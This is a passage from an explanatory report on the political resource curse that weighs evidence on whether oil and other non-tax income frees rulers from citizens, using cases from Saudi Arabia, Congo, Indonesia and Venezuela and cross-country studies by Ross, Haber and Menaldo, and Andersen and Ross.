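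Russia and Prussia also survived and expanded, which is evidence against the idea that war eliminated states that taxed without consent. The premise that bargaining serves rulers better than force seems to hold mainly where taxpayers can move or hide their wealth. Modern tax administration has weakened that premise further. When employers deduct income tax before paying wages, employees never hold the money and so cannot refuse to hand it over.

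### Saudi Arabia's value-added tax

Oil prices fell sharply in 2014, and in January 2018 Saudi Arabia introduced a value-added tax of 5 per cent. It tripled the rate to 15 per cent in July 2020, after oil prices collapsed again. By 2021 taxes on goods and services supplied roughly a quarter of state revenue. This is a hard test of the idea that taxing citizens makes rulers answer to them, because the government of a textbook rentier state now needed its people's money.

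The tax did not bring them representation. The country still has no elected national legislature, and the king appoints the members of a consultative council that cannot block a tax. Within days of introducing the tax in 2018, amid complaints about the cost of living, the king granted state employees an extra 1,000 riyals a month. But in 2020, when the government was shorter of money than before, it ended that allowance and tripled the tax in the same announcement. If a ruler's need for revenue were enough to give citizens a say, they should have gained more in 2020 than in 2018.

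One defence of the theory is that citizens cannot easily withhold value-added tax. A household that spends 10,000 riyals a month on taxable goods pays 1,500 riyals of the tax at the till. To withhold half of that, it would have to give up 5,000 riyals' worth of purchases. A household that owes 1,500 riyals in property tax can withhold half simply by not paying it. The new tax therefore raised the share of revenue that came from taxes while adding little to the government's fiscal dependence. Oil still supplied more than half of revenue, and foreign residents, who make up about two fifths of the population, paid the tax without any claim to a vote. A weaker defence is that too little time has passed. The English dispute did last most of a century, but the theory could never be disproved if it were always allowed more time.

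The Saudi case is therefore strong evidence against the general claim that taxation leads to representation, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that rulers make concessions to people who can refuse to pay taxes.

### Taxes compared with services

Ross (2004), in *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?*, tested two versions of the argument on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. The first says that governments become more democratic when they take more of their citizens' income. The second says that they become more democratic when taxes are higher relative to the services citizens receive. He found support only for the second.

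Suppose a government takes 20 per cent of national income in tax and provides services worth the same amount. If it raises both to 30 per cent, citizens still get what they pay for, but if it raises only the tax, they have a grievance. Ross found that only the second kind of tax increase is associated with a move towards democracy.

This finding fits the political resource curse well, since oil income lets a government provide services worth more than the taxes it collects. But the ratio of taxes to services also rises when a government cuts services and keeps taxes the same. A bankrupt dictatorship that stops paying its teachers may fall because people are angry about the schools or because its soldiers have also gone unpaid, and neither cause involves a bargain over taxes. Cross-country data cannot easily separate these explanations, which is one reason researchers turned to experiments.

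### A first property tax in Kananga

The most direct test comes from Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government began a campaign to collect property tax from ordinary residents, most of whom had never been asked to pay a formal tax. For the research, it chose at random which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods would receive the campaign first. Collectors went door to door, wrote a tax number on the wall of each house and asked for payment on the spot. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were supposed to go to the tax ministry to pay, and almost none did.

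Weigel reports in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* that the campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1 to 11.6 per cent. To measure whether residents sought a voice in government, he recorded who attended town hall meetings with officials and who put an evaluation of the government into a drop box in the city centre. In the untaxed neighbourhoods, 16 per cent of residents did at least one of these things. The campaign raised that share by 5 percentage points, or 31 per cent, even though taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in travel and lost time. The effect did not appear to fade between four and thirteen months after the collectors' visits.

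People who had paid took part no more often than those who had not, though one might expect them to feel most entitled to a say. In the taxed neighbourhoods, participants tended to be residents whom the collectors had registered but who had not paid. This would make sense if people were bargaining, because someone who has already paid has less tax left to withhold. Most comments at the meetings asked for public works or a more open government in exchange for future taxes. One resident complained that the government had ignored erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?"

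Bargaining explains only part of the participation. Some people who had paid still attended, though they had no payment left to withhold that year. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods also came to believe that the government collected more revenue and lost less of it to theft, so some may have taken part because they now thought the government could get something done. But people whom the collectors visited several times should have received a stronger signal of the state's ability, and they took part no more than people visited once, which counts against this explanation. Weigel concludes that bargaining fits the evidence best, but that the change in beliefs also played some part.

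ICTD, a research centre on tax in developing countries, points out that the campaign was the first of its kind in the city, and that the effect may wear off as people get used to paying. The experiment also measured only what citizens did. The government held the meetings and read the evaluations, but it gave nobody the power to refuse a tax. It had little fiscal reason to grant that power, because even after the campaign property tax supplied just under 5 per cent of provincial revenue. If half the payers had stopped paying, the government would have lost about 2.5 per cent of its budget. Kananga's residents were trying to bargain with a government that was closer to the oil-funded ruler than to the tax-funded one.

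### A simulated tax in Indonesia

In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) directly compared taxes with windfalls. The study included 1,863 adults from 93 villages in Blora, an oil-producing district of Java whose government is funded mainly by transfers from the central government. Canvassers visited the participants at home in the months before a local election and paid them for their time.

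Participants in the tax group earned 14,000 rupiah (about $1.40). The canvasser took back 4,000 as a pretend tax, put it on a board that represented the district budget, and added 6,000 from other sources. Participants in the windfall group earned 10,000 and kept it all. The canvasser then laid out a separate 10,000 for the district budget and explained that 8,000 of it came from transfers, natural resources and other windfalls. Everyone finished with the same income and saw a budget of the same size. The groups differed in whether they paid towards the budget and in which source of revenue the canvasser stressed.

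The tax raised the share of people willing to monitor the budget by 5 percentage points. Participants also received a postcard on which they could say either that they were satisfied with the district government or that they wanted it to do better. Returning it meant walking about ten minutes to a mailbox. The tax made people more critical, raising the share who returned the card as a complaint by 6 percentage points, but it did not raise the total number of cards returned.

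Paler also showed half of the participants how the district really spent its money, with only about 30 per cent going to programmes and services for citizens. The share who thought the government was doing worse than they had believed rose by 44 points, about equally in both groups. People in the windfall group cared just as much about waste once they knew of it. This counts against the view that oil money makes citizens indifferent, and it suggests that publishing accounts might do more than imposing a tax.

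In 2022, other researchers reran her code on her data and reproduced seven of her eight claims, according to the *Keeping the Public Purse* entry in FORRT's atlas of replications. This checked her calculations, but nobody repeated the visits. People may also feel less strongly about a pretend tax on money they received minutes earlier than about a real tax on a harvest or a wage.

### How governments spend tax money

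Experiments on citizens cannot show whether governments respond, but two studies of local government provide more direct evidence. Lucie Gadenne studied Brazilian municipalities that joined a national programme at different times to improve their tax collection. She reported in 2017 that the extra tax money went into more and better school facilities. Extra grants from the central government made no measurable difference to local infrastructure, although the municipalities could spend them in the same way.

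Luis Martínez made a similar comparison in Colombia between property tax and oil royalties. Property tax revenue there rises when officials revalue a municipality's land, and royalties rise with the world oil price, so neither depends much on how good the mayor is. Martínez found that property tax revenue improved local public services more than the same amount of royalties did.

These results support the idea that governments treat tax money more carefully, but citizens' power to withhold it is only one possible reason. A town that improves its tax records may become better run in other ways too. Royalties rise and fall with the oil price, so a mayor who expects a boom to end has reason not to spend them on hiring teachers. Voters may also know roughly how much tax they paid but not how much the town received in royalties. And although residents got better services, they already elected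 their mayors and gained no new power over them.

Evidence from Indonesia casts some doubt on the premise that other income replaces the need to tax. *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior* compares neighbouring districts on either side of provincial borders, where a 1999 reform gave resource income to some and not to others. It reports that the districts with a windfall spent more and did not lower local taxes, as if their rulers wanted both kinds of income. But Indonesian districts raise little tax of their own and have limited authority over it, so they had little to cut. A national government with power over income tax could cut much more, or do without the tax entirely, as several Gulf monarchies always have.

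### When people think of oil money as their own

Brandon de la Cuesta, Lucy Martin, Helen Milner and Daniel Nielson tested the citizens' side of the argument more broadly in six experiments in Ghana and Uganda, published in 2021. They varied whether public money came from taxes, oil or foreign aid and measured how willing people were to hold officials to account for it. People reacted to all three in much the same way, which is evidence against the idea that oil income makes citizens passive because they did not earn it.

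In related work, the same four researchers argue that what matters is whether people feel the money belongs to them. People may feel this about taxes because they paid them, but also about oil because it comes from their country's soil. Paler likewise traced part of her result to a stronger sense of ownership over the budget. Alvarado and co-authors (2024) tested the idea in Peruvian districts that receive fees from mining companies. Their survey experiment varied the source of the money and people's sense of ownership while holding the size of the budget constant. They found it easier to change how people felt about taxes than about windfalls, but many people were hardly aware of the taxes they paid, which kept them from regarding tax revenue as theirs.

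The Ghana and Uganda results can be reconciled with those from Kananga because the experiments changed different things. The Ghana and Uganda experiments changed the source of the public money, while in Kananga a collector came to the door and asked for payment, which gave residents something to refuse. People may be equally angry about stolen oil money and stolen taxes, but they can stop paying taxes, whereas oil revenue doesn't depend on their approval. The political resource curse can therefore operate even if oil doesn't make citizens passive, as long as their anger does less harm to the ruler. The Ghana and Uganda results count against one psychological version of the theory, in which people don't care about money they never earned, but leave the version about leverage largely untested.

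### The strongest and weakest premises

Few dispute that rulers need revenue. Of the premises that are disputed, the best supported is that citizens can withhold taxes and will use this power to make demands. In Kananga, nearly nine in ten property owners in the taxed neighbourhoods did not pay, even after a collector had visited, and many residents spent a day's income to tell the government what it would have to do before they would pay. This evidence comes from a randomised experiment with a real tax, but only in one city, where the state is very weak. People have much less to withhold where employers and shops collect the taxes, as in Saudi Arabia.

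The premise that bargaining raises more revenue than force holds only in some places, depending mainly on how easily people can move or hide what they own. The premise that other income removes the need to bargain is sound, since a ruler with other income needs less from taxpayers, but it applies only where taxpayers had some bargaining power to begin with.

The weakest premise is that citizens receive representation in return for taxes. Governments can offer many other things without sharing power. Brazilian and Colombian towns provided better services, and the Saudi king handed out a cash allowance that he later withdrew. None of the experiments showed a government giving up power. England is still the strongest case for the premise, but it already had a parliament, it needed a navy more than an army, and the bargain left most taxpayers without a vote. A ruler who no longer needs taxes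 has therefore lost one reason to consult his citizens, but that reason may never have been enough by itself.

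## How resource income pays for loyalty and repression, and why the pattern persists

A ruler who does not need taxes can ignore a tax strike, but his citizens can still protest, organise or rebel. Resource income gives him money to prevent this. Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) draws on case studies of oil states to describe how a government can use this money to keep taxes low, win support, stop independent groups from forming, and pay for police and soldiers.

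### What the money buys

Low taxes remove a grievance. The political scientist Jill Crystal found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants whose money they had previously relied on. Eoin McGuirk found a similar pattern among ordinary people in surveys from 15 African countries. Ross reports in a later review that where resource rents rose, people thought the government enforced taxes less, and they also demanded democracy less.

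Spending lets a ruler choose whom to reward. A tax cut benefits everyone who would have paid the tax, but a government job goes to a particular person, who can lose it for joining the opposition.

Independent groups such as trade unions and business associations make it easier for citizens to act together. Kiren Chaudhry argues that Middle Eastern governments used oil money in the 1970s to destroy independent civic institutions and create others that served the state. Ruth First, writing about Libya, saw no such consistent policy, but found that the state's own businesses left private ones little room to grow. Whether or not a government intends to weaken independent groups, a builder whose only large customer is the government is unlikely to finance its opponents.

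Oil money can also pay for repression. The Republic of Congo used an oil boom in the 1990s to build up its army and train a special presidential guard. But police and soldiers must be willing to obey. Iran spent much of its oil income on the military before 1979, and a revolution still overthrew the shah. AI in policing and armies might make governments less dependent on that willingness.

Ross tested these mechanisms on data from up to 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, scoring each government from 0 to 10 for democracy. If oil harms democracy by keeping taxes low, its apparent effect should shrink once the comparison accounts for differences in taxes. The same reasoning applies to the other mechanisms.

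| Mechanism | What Ross measured | Link with democracy | Oil's apparent effect after allowing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low taxes | Share of revenue from personal and corporate taxes | Higher taxes, more democracy | 17 per cent smaller |
| Spending | Government purchases and wages, relative to GDP | More spending, less democracy | 7 per cent smaller |
| Preventing groups | Government's share of GDP | Larger government, less democracy | Unchanged |
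| Repression | Military spending, relative to GNP | More spending, less democracy (weak) | 6 per cent smaller |
| Repression | Soldiers as a share of the labour force | More soldiers, less democracy | 7 per cent larger |

Low taxes explain more of oil's apparent effect than the other factors tested, but still only about a sixth of it. The link between taxes and democracy also faded within two or three years, which suggests that people respond to a tax rise quickly or not at all. Ross considers the results consistent with all parts of the theory. But his measure of whether governments prevent groups from forming fails his own test, because controlling for it doesn't change oil's apparent effect. This may be because he uses the size of the government, which is a poor guide to whether it tolerates trade unions. Military budgets are also an incomplete measure of repression, because they leave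 out much of what a state spends on police and informers.

### Saudi Arabia's spending in 2011

Uprisings brought down the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt in early 2011, and Saudi activists called for a "day of rage" on 11 March. On 23 February, King Abdullah returned from three months abroad and announced 19 measures on housing, prices, unemployment and education. Early reports put their cost at $10.7 billion, but a bank economist quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah promises $36 billion in benefits* (2011) estimated more than three times as much. The World's *Saudi king announces $10.7 billion spending, social benefits* noted that the package contained no political reforms.

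Few people protested on 11 March. A week later the king announced a much larger package. Arab News listed two months' extra salary for all government employees, including soldiers, a monthly payment of 2,000 riyals (about 530 dollars) to the unemployed, and 250 billion riyals for 500,000 homes. The king also ordered 60,000 new military and security jobs, according to The Express Tribune's *Saudi king orders $100 billion in social benefits*, which cited a bank's estimate of 93 billion dollars for the benefits. The government gave no total. Together the estimates for the two packages come to 129 billion dollars, or nearly 7,000 dollars for each Saudi citizen, though the homes would take years to build.

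The decrees bought loyalty and force at the same time, since a job in the interior ministry provides a family with an income and adds an officer to the state's police. They also allocated 500 million riyals to preaching offices and organisations that teach the Qur'an. The Saudi clergy had influence of its own, and this money gave it a reason to stay on the government's side. HuffPost reported that the king promised more money for the religious police and told the media to respect clerics.

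It is harder to say whether the spending kept the country quiet. The March package came too late to explain why so few people protested on 11 March. *No Tipping Point Yet* (2011), a New York Times commentary published three days after the planned protest, credited a mixture of welfare, religious persuasion and threats of force. The Saudi case offers no way to separate their effects. In neighbouring Bahrain, the king gave each family 1,000 dinars (about 2,650 dollars) in February, just before the date set for protests. Huge crowds came out anyway, and the government crushed the protests in March, after Saudi troops arrived to support it.

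### Why a dictator might allow a free press

That spring the Saudi king also issued a media law that further restricted what journalists could publish, according to the *Country Report Saudi Arabia May 2011*. Censorship protects a ruler from criticism, but it also keeps him from learning what his officials are doing. An official who takes bribes or neglects the roads will not report it himself. The secret police could watch him, but they are officials too and may take a share of the bribes.

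In *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media*, Egorov, Guriev and Sonin (2009) argue that a dictator weighs this loss of information against the danger of letting citizens learn how badly he governs. A dictator without oil needs competent officials because his income depends on a working economy, while one with oil can tolerate incompetent officials.

Suppose two dictators each have an income of 100. One gets 80 from taxing the economy and 20 from oil, and the other gets 20 from taxes and 80 from oil. A free press would make officials work better and raise tax revenue by a quarter, but it would also give each dictator a one-in-ten chance of losing power and all his income. The tax-funded dictator's income would rise to 120, worth 108 on average given that risk, so he gains from allowing a free press. The oil-funded dictator's income would rise only to 105, worth 94.5 on average, so he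 censors. With these numbers, a dictator gains from a free press only if taxes supply more than about 44 of his original 100.

Egorov and colleagues found that oil-rich countries had less free media, especially among non-democracies. The result held when they controlled for fixed differences between countries, so a lasting feature such as religion or colonial history cannot explain it. They argue that oil-rich dictators have less need of good officials, and so less need of a free press, but oil might also reduce press freedom simply by paying for more censors. Separating the two explanations would require evidence on whether the dictators who censored most really had less need of good officials.

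### How the pattern feeds itself

These uses of money can form a loop:

1. Rents pay for police, soldiers and supporters.
2. Police, soldiers and supporters keep rivals away from the oilfields and the treasury, so the ruler keeps the rents.
3. With the rents secure, he has little reason to tax citizens or to build up businesses he could tax. Rich, independent business owners might even challenge him.
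4. The private economy stays weak and the tax offices stay small, so taxes bring in little.
5. He depends on the rents even more, and has more to lose if someone else takes them.

There is evidence for some of the links. Nusrat Molla, a researcher at Princeton, cites an estimate that every 1 per cent of GDP earned from resources is associated with a fall of 0.2 percentage points in taxes as a share of GDP. The estimate appears in *The ‘Resource Curse’*, a 2026 university article that shares its title with the Elcano survey. Suppose a state that collects 20 per cent of GDP in taxes begins to receive another 20 per cent from oil. By this estimate, its taxes would fall to 16 per cent of GDP, and oil would supply 56 per cent of its revenue. If taxes had stayed the same, oil would still have supplied 50 per cent. Most of the state's new dependence on oil would therefore come directly from the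 oil money, and only a little from the fall in taxes.

Taxes may also fall for reasons unrelated to keeping citizens quiet. Arezki and Rota-Graziosi (2026), in *Power fragmentation and the resource curse*, describe a finance minister who wants to protect revenue and a mines minister who wants to attract investors with tax breaks. The state gave up more revenue through tax breaks and collected less tax overall where the mines minister shared a birthplace or ethnic group with the head of government. These tax breaks benefit investors, and ordinary taxpayers may get no relief.

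Evidence linking resource income to a weak private economy is mixed. *Arab Spring and Labor Markets* reports that the International Monetary Fund warned that higher public salaries and generous unemployment payments discourage Gulf citizens from seeking private jobs. Ross also tested whether oil hinders democracy by keeping people out of skilled work in industry and services. Countries with more such workers tended to be more democratic, but he found only weak evidence that oil reduced their number.

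Limits on the ruler's power can break this cycle. Masi and colleagues (2024) found that rents from point-source resources weaken a state's ability to collect taxes, but not where institutions constrain the executive. This fits Wiens's model, in which it is best to set the limits before the income arrives.

Even if every link in the loop holds, the decline can level off. Suppose tax revenue falls by 10, and the ruler responds by neglecting courts, schools and tax offices. If that neglect reduces revenue by another 5 the next year, then 2.5, and so on, the total loss approaches 20, twice the original fall. If each loss of 10 instead led to a further loss of 12, revenue would keep falling until hardly any remained.

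Other feedback loops only resist change. When protest threatened the Saudi government in 2011, it spent more on loyalty and force, and the country changed little. Such spending can preserve an autocracy for decades without making it more autocratic. If a democracy finds oil, an amplifying loop could turn a small loss of accountability into a large one, while a loop that resists change would tend to keep the democracy in place.

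### A model with two destinations

In *Institutional dynamics produce resource curse traps*, Molla, Levin and Weber (2026) built a mathematical model of a self-reinforcing loop in regions that depend on resource extraction. They developed it after field visits to Appalachia, a US coal-mining region. In the model, extraction crowds out other industries and public institutions weaken. The model also includes human capital, such as education and skills, and social capital, the ties that help people work together.

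Regions in the model end up with either a diversified economy and strong institutions or a resource trap, with few industries and weak institutions. Molla compares public institutions to a pipeline that carries resource income into schools, roads and other services. Extraction causes leaks, for example through corruption. Less money then reaches the services that other industries need, so the region relies more on extraction, which weakens its institutions further.

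Where a region ends up depends on its human and social capital when extraction begins. In a simplified, invented example, each region has a score from 0 to 100 for its skills and institutions. Above 40 the score climbs towards 80, and below 40 it sinks towards 10. A region at 45 that loses 10 points in a slump drops to 35 and then slides to 10. If it regains those 10 points when the slump ends, it reaches only 20 and sinks again. It would need to gain more than 30 points at once to escape.

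A fall in commodity prices can cause such a slide in the published model too. If resource income pays for services that other industries need, a slump can damage those industries as well and leave the region more dependent on its resource. The researchers call the change irreversible, in the sense that better conditions alone may not undo it, though large investment in people, communities and infrastructure could still push a region out of the trap. For places where mining is just beginning, they recommend building strong institutions and democratic safeguards to avoid the trap.

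In the model, these assumptions are enough to produce a trap. The model does not establish that any particular country is in one, or measure where the threshold lies. It is also about development more than power. A region can be in a resource trap while its people can still vote out their government, as people in Appalachia can.

### When the income falls

If resource income frees a ruler from his citizens, losing it should make him need them again. Venezuela is a severe test of this idea. The price of oil roughly halved in the second half of 2014, the badly run state oil company produced less each year, and US sanctions in 2019 closed off its most important market. The economy shrank by about three quarters in less than a decade, and more than seven million people left.

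Venezuelans did demand a change of government. The opposition won a large majority in parliament in December 2015, but courts loyal to the government blocked its laws, and in 2017 the government created a rival assembly. After the presidential election of 2024, the electoral authority declared Nicolás Maduro the winner without publishing detailed results. The opposition published tally sheets from polling stations that gave its candidate about two thirds of the vote.

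Maduro survived partly by spending the money that remained on the people who could remove him. His government let hospitals and power stations decay, but it put army officers in charge of food supplies and, in 2017, the oil company. Local committees tied to the ruling party distributed subsidised boxes of food. As people grew poorer, they found the boxes harder to give up, so the government could buy more obedience with less money.

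The government also turned to income that citizens could not easily withhold. It expanded gold mining, another point-source industry, and printed money, which took purchasing power from anyone who held the national currency. People protected themselves by using dollars, and from 2019 the government largely tolerated this. This was a concession to people who could refuse to hold the currency, but it gave them no say in government. Ordinary taxes could not fill the gap quickly, because years of expropriation and price controls had left few healthy firms to tax.

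US forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became interim president. Eleven months later the same political movement still ran the state and there was no election date, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026). The United States wanted Venezuela to renew its top court and then its electoral authority before Rodríguez declared the presidency vacant, which would start a six-month period for calling an election. The opposition leader, María Corina Machado, returned from exile in October and wanted a vote in 2027.

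In early December, Jorge Rodríguez, the president of parliament and the interim president's brother, promised to accept the result of any constitutional election, as The Rio Times' *Venezuela Ruling Party Vows to Accept Votes* (2026) reported. The interim president had also promised pardons, but none had appeared by 4 December. The Rio Times' *Venezuela Party Demands Pardons, Vote Date* (2026) cited a count of 319 political prisoners in mid-November, more than half of whom had not been convicted.

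Caracol Radio's *¿Qué se sabe de las elecciones presidenciales en Venezuela?* (2026) reports that Delcy Rodríguez has called it irresponsible to hold early elections before rebuilding Venezuela's material base, and that her brother has named economic stability and the recovery of the oil industry as the main priority. The risk is that if oil income recovers first, the government will have more money to win an election or postpone one. The government has also reached an oil agreement with the United States, so it has a powerful foreign government to satisfy as well as its own citizens.

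A fall in income sometimes leads to concessions, though Venezuela shows that losing the rent need not restore accountability. Jordan, which has little oil, lived partly on foreign aid and on money sent home by workers in the Gulf. Both declined in the 1980s, and Laurie Brand, in a study that Ross cites, argued that this increased the pressure for political representation. In 1989, riots over price rises began in southern towns that had long supported the monarchy, so repression there would have been risky. The king then held the first general election in more than twenty years, but he kept the power to dissolve parliament.

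### Rents may protect democracies too

Some researchers think that rents help stabilize whichever kind of government is already in place. Scholars had asked whether oil hinders democracy and whether foreign aid promotes it. Morrison's *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* (2009) treats oil revenue and aid as the same kind of income, since a government receives both without taxing its citizens, and links this income to greater stability in both dictatorships and democracies.

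Ross's review explains that dictatorships and democracies achieve this stability differently. Income from sources other than taxes is associated with higher social spending in dictatorships and lower taxes on elites in democracies. This makes sense if each government uses the money to calm the group most likely to overthrow it. A dictator may fear the poor majority, while an elected government may fear rich people who would support a coup to avoid taxes.

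Thad Dunning argues that oil can help to create democracy in very unequal countries. Suppose voters there would elect a government that spends $30 million more on the poor. The rich would pay all of it without oil, but only $5 million if the government had $25 million in oil income. If keeping a dictatorship in power costs the rich $15 million, they would resist democracy without oil and accept it with oil. The argument works only if the rich were not already receiving most of the oil money, because otherwise democracy would cost them that money too. In more equal countries the rich have less to fear from taxes, so control of the oil matters more, and Dunning expects oil to hinder democracy.

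Latin America, where inequality is high, fits his account. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. Venezuela had elected governments for four decades from the late 1950s, when many of its neighbours had military rule. Its party system broke down after oil income per person fell sharply in the 1980s and 1990s. On this view, this fall weakened a democracy, just as the later fall might have been expected to weaken an autocracy.

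Studies disagree about how oil affects established democracies. Ross's review cites several that found oil made democracies more stable, others that found no such effect, and a few that found it helped rich democracies but harmed poor ones. In his view, there is much stronger evidence that oil keeps autocracies in place. These findings are more consistent with a loop that resists change than with one that steadily pushes every oil state towards autocracy.

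Even when a democracy survives its resource income, that income can make it harder for voters to replace bad officials. Seven studies of local or regional politics, in countries including Brazil, India and the United States, found that windfalls helped elected officials stay in office longer. In Brazil, windfalls were also associated with less educated mayoral candidates. In mineral-rich parts of India, higher world mineral prices led to more candidates with criminal records winning office.

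## Does oil make governments less democratic? The evidence

If oil income frees rulers from their citizens, countries with a lot of it should be less democratic than similar countries without it. On average they are. Researchers still disagree about whether oil is the reason, and much of the disagreement is over whether to compare an oil state with other countries or with the same country before it had oil.

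### Comparing one country with another

Until 2001 most of the evidence came from case studies of the Middle East, where nearly every government had been authoritarian since independence. Someone who studies only Kuwait, Iraq and Saudi Arabia cannot tell whether oil, religion or colonial history explains their politics. Ross's 2001 study, which tested the effects of taxes, spending and repression, also compared countries across the world, using 2,183 yearly observations from 1971 to 1997. He measured oil by fuel exports as a share of GDP and compared this with each government's score on his 0-to-10 democracy scale five years later. He controlled for income per head, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the country's democracy score at the start of the five years.

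Each additional percentage point of GDP in fuel exports was associated with a democracy score about 0.035 points lower. Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait exported fuel worth about 45 per cent of GDP, so their predicted loss is roughly 1.5 points. The predicted loss for a country equally dependent on metals and other minerals is 2.1 points. Exports of food and other farm goods had no such effect, which fits the theory, because farming yields little rent and employs many people. The estimate for oil shrank by about 60 per cent but did not disappear when the model allowed for whatever else the seven states of the Arabian Peninsula have in common.

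New oil also makes a country richer, and richer countries tend to be more democratic, so the two effects work in opposite directions. Suppose a country of 20 million people discovers a field producing 10 billion dollars' worth of oil a year. The model predicts a loss of 0.93 points if income per head was 800 dollars before the discovery, but only 0.16 points if it was 8,000 dollars.

In a footnote to the same article, Ross reported a result that foreshadowed the main objection to it. When he gave each country its own baseline, which amounts to comparing it only with itself at other times, oil and minerals no longer had a detectable effect. Only income and the country's earlier democracy score did.

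### Following countries over two centuries

Comparing countries that have oil with countries that don't can mislead, because they may have differed before anyone drilled. Suppose an oil state scores 2 for democracy and its neighbour without oil scores 8. If the oil state already scored 2 before drilling began, oil did not cause the 6-point gap. The cause was something older, perhaps a conquest or a long-lived monarchy, that the researcher may have no way to measure. Egorov and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on press freedom by comparing each country with its own past.

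Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that lasting differences of this kind had misled earlier researchers. They assembled data from 1800 to 2006, which covered many countries both before and after they had resource income. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as that income rose, and in many of their tests countries became more democratic. They also examined 53 resource-reliant countries one at a time. They classed 45 as unaffected by resources or better off for having them, and thought the other eight might have suffered a curse.

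### When governments took over the oil

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis with the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. They found no strong evidence of a curse from 1800 to the 1970s, but found that oil strongly inhibited democratisation from about 1980.

An average over the whole two-century record mostly reflects years when there were hardly any oil states. By their count, no country produced at least $100 worth of oil per person, at 2007 prices, until Mexico did in 1918. Only four countries did so in 1949, but 49 did in 2006.

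Between 1940 and 1980, countries above the 100-dollar line became democratic at almost the same rate as the rest. After 1980, countries below the line became democratic at more than twice the rate of those above it. With the line at 500 dollars, the difference was fivefold. Andersen and Ross also found the post-1980 effect when they compared countries with their own past, as sceptics had insisted they should. The effect held whichever year between 1982 and 1990 they used as the break, and it was larger when they allowed three, five or seven years, rather than one, for oil to affect a government.

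They also objected to the tally of 53 countries. Suppose that over thirty years the average score rises from 2 to 3 in oil states and from 2 to 6 elsewhere. A researcher who looks only at oil states would see that they had become more democratic on average and might conclude that oil did no harm, even though they had fallen 3 points behind the other countries. Haber and Menaldo did use comparison countries in other tests, so this objection weakens their country-by-country evidence more than the rest of their case.

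Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the money. Until the late 1960s, seven large Western companies, including the forerunners of Exxon, Chevron and BP, took most of the rent from oil produced outside the West. They controlled the wells, tankers and marketing, and could book profits outside the producing country by selling oil cheaply between their own subsidiaries. In the late 1940s, the British government collected more in tax from the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company than Iran received in royalties.

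In the 1970s almost every oil exporter in the developing world seized foreign companies' assets, with the largest wave between 1973 and 1976. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates created state companies to run the industry, while Iraq used one it already had. Governments that did not seize assets still won better terms, because the companies feared they might. Rulers could now fund themselves by selling oil, and many used the state oil company to hand out jobs and contracts.

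This matters because the political resource curse is a claim about a ruler's income. Oil that enriches shareholders in London or New York leaves the local ruler as short of money as before, and he still has to raise taxes. If Andersen and Ross are right, we can infer little about a country's politics from the presence of oil until we know who captures the rent.

Research on diamonds supports the same conclusion. According to Ross's review, Jørgen Andersen and Silje Aslaksen found that diamonds from deep mines helped authoritarian rulers stay in office, while riverbed diamonds, which are much harder to control, could shorten their time in power.

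A more direct test would use the money governments actually receive from natural resources, but researchers long lacked good data on it. In 2014, Wilson Prichard and colleagues used a much improved dataset of this revenue and found that it had a large effect on the persistence of autocracy. The result held up under a wide range of statistical methods.

### Whether nationalisation was the cause

The timing fits the ownership explanation, but two other things changed in the same decade. One was the price of oil, which roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74 and more than doubled again by 1980. Suppose a barrel yields 2 dollars of rent and the government gets half. If the rent rises to 10 dollars and the government's share to nine tenths, its income per barrel rises from 1 dollar to 9 dollars. The higher price contributes more to this increase than the change of ownership, because the price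 alone would have raised the government's income to 5 dollars and the larger share alone to only 1.80 dollars.

The effects of nationalisation and higher oil prices are hard to separate, since control of the wells also allowed exporting governments to restrict output and raise the price. Governments' share of oil profits had already been growing before nationalisation. Saudi Arabia agreed to split profits equally with its American concession holders in 1950, and other producers obtained similar terms in the following years. If oil's effect on democracy depends on how much rent a ruler captures, some effect should perhaps have appeared before 1980.

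The other change was that from the mid-1970s many autocracies became democracies, first in southern Europe, then in Latin America, eastern Europe and parts of Africa and Asia. When hardly any autocracies are becoming democracies, oil has hardly any transitions to prevent, so its effect would be hard to detect even if it had been there all along.

A better test would be whether each country's politics changed after it nationalised its oil, since countries did so in different years. Mexico nationalised its oil in 1938, more than three decades before most exporters, and the same party then governed until 2000. But that party was already in power in 1938, and Mexico exported little oil for much of the period, so this one early case cannot establish whether nationalisation makes governments less democratic.

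Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes also found the break: higher oil wealth deterred democratic transitions between 1980 and 2007, but not between 1947 and 1979. As Ross reports, they also found that a critical part of Haber and Menaldo's analysis left out 51 autocracies, including every oil-rich state that had never become democratic. A test that compares countries with their own past can easily lose such cases. If the outcome is whether a country is democratic, a country that never has been shows no change and adds nothing to the estimate. Yet oil may have done most to prevent change in these countries.

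Less is certain about the earlier period. In the published abstract of *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross say only that Haber and Menaldo "might be correct" for the years before the 1970s.

### Does bad government cause oil dependence?

Comparing a country with its own past does not rule out reverse causation, the possibility raised earlier that bad government makes a country dependent on oil. Suppose a country exports 5 billion dollars' worth of oil and has an economy of 50 billion. A new dictator confiscates businesses, investors leave, and the economy shrinks to 20 billion. Oil exports rise from 10 to 25 per cent of GDP, although the country exports no more oil than before. A researcher who saw dictatorship and oil dependence increase together might wrongly conclude that oil had caused the dictatorship.

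Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who made this argument about civil war, also apply it to weak institutions. They found that countries with abundant resources tended to have better institutions and faster growth, according to *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), a post from New York University's Development Research Institute.

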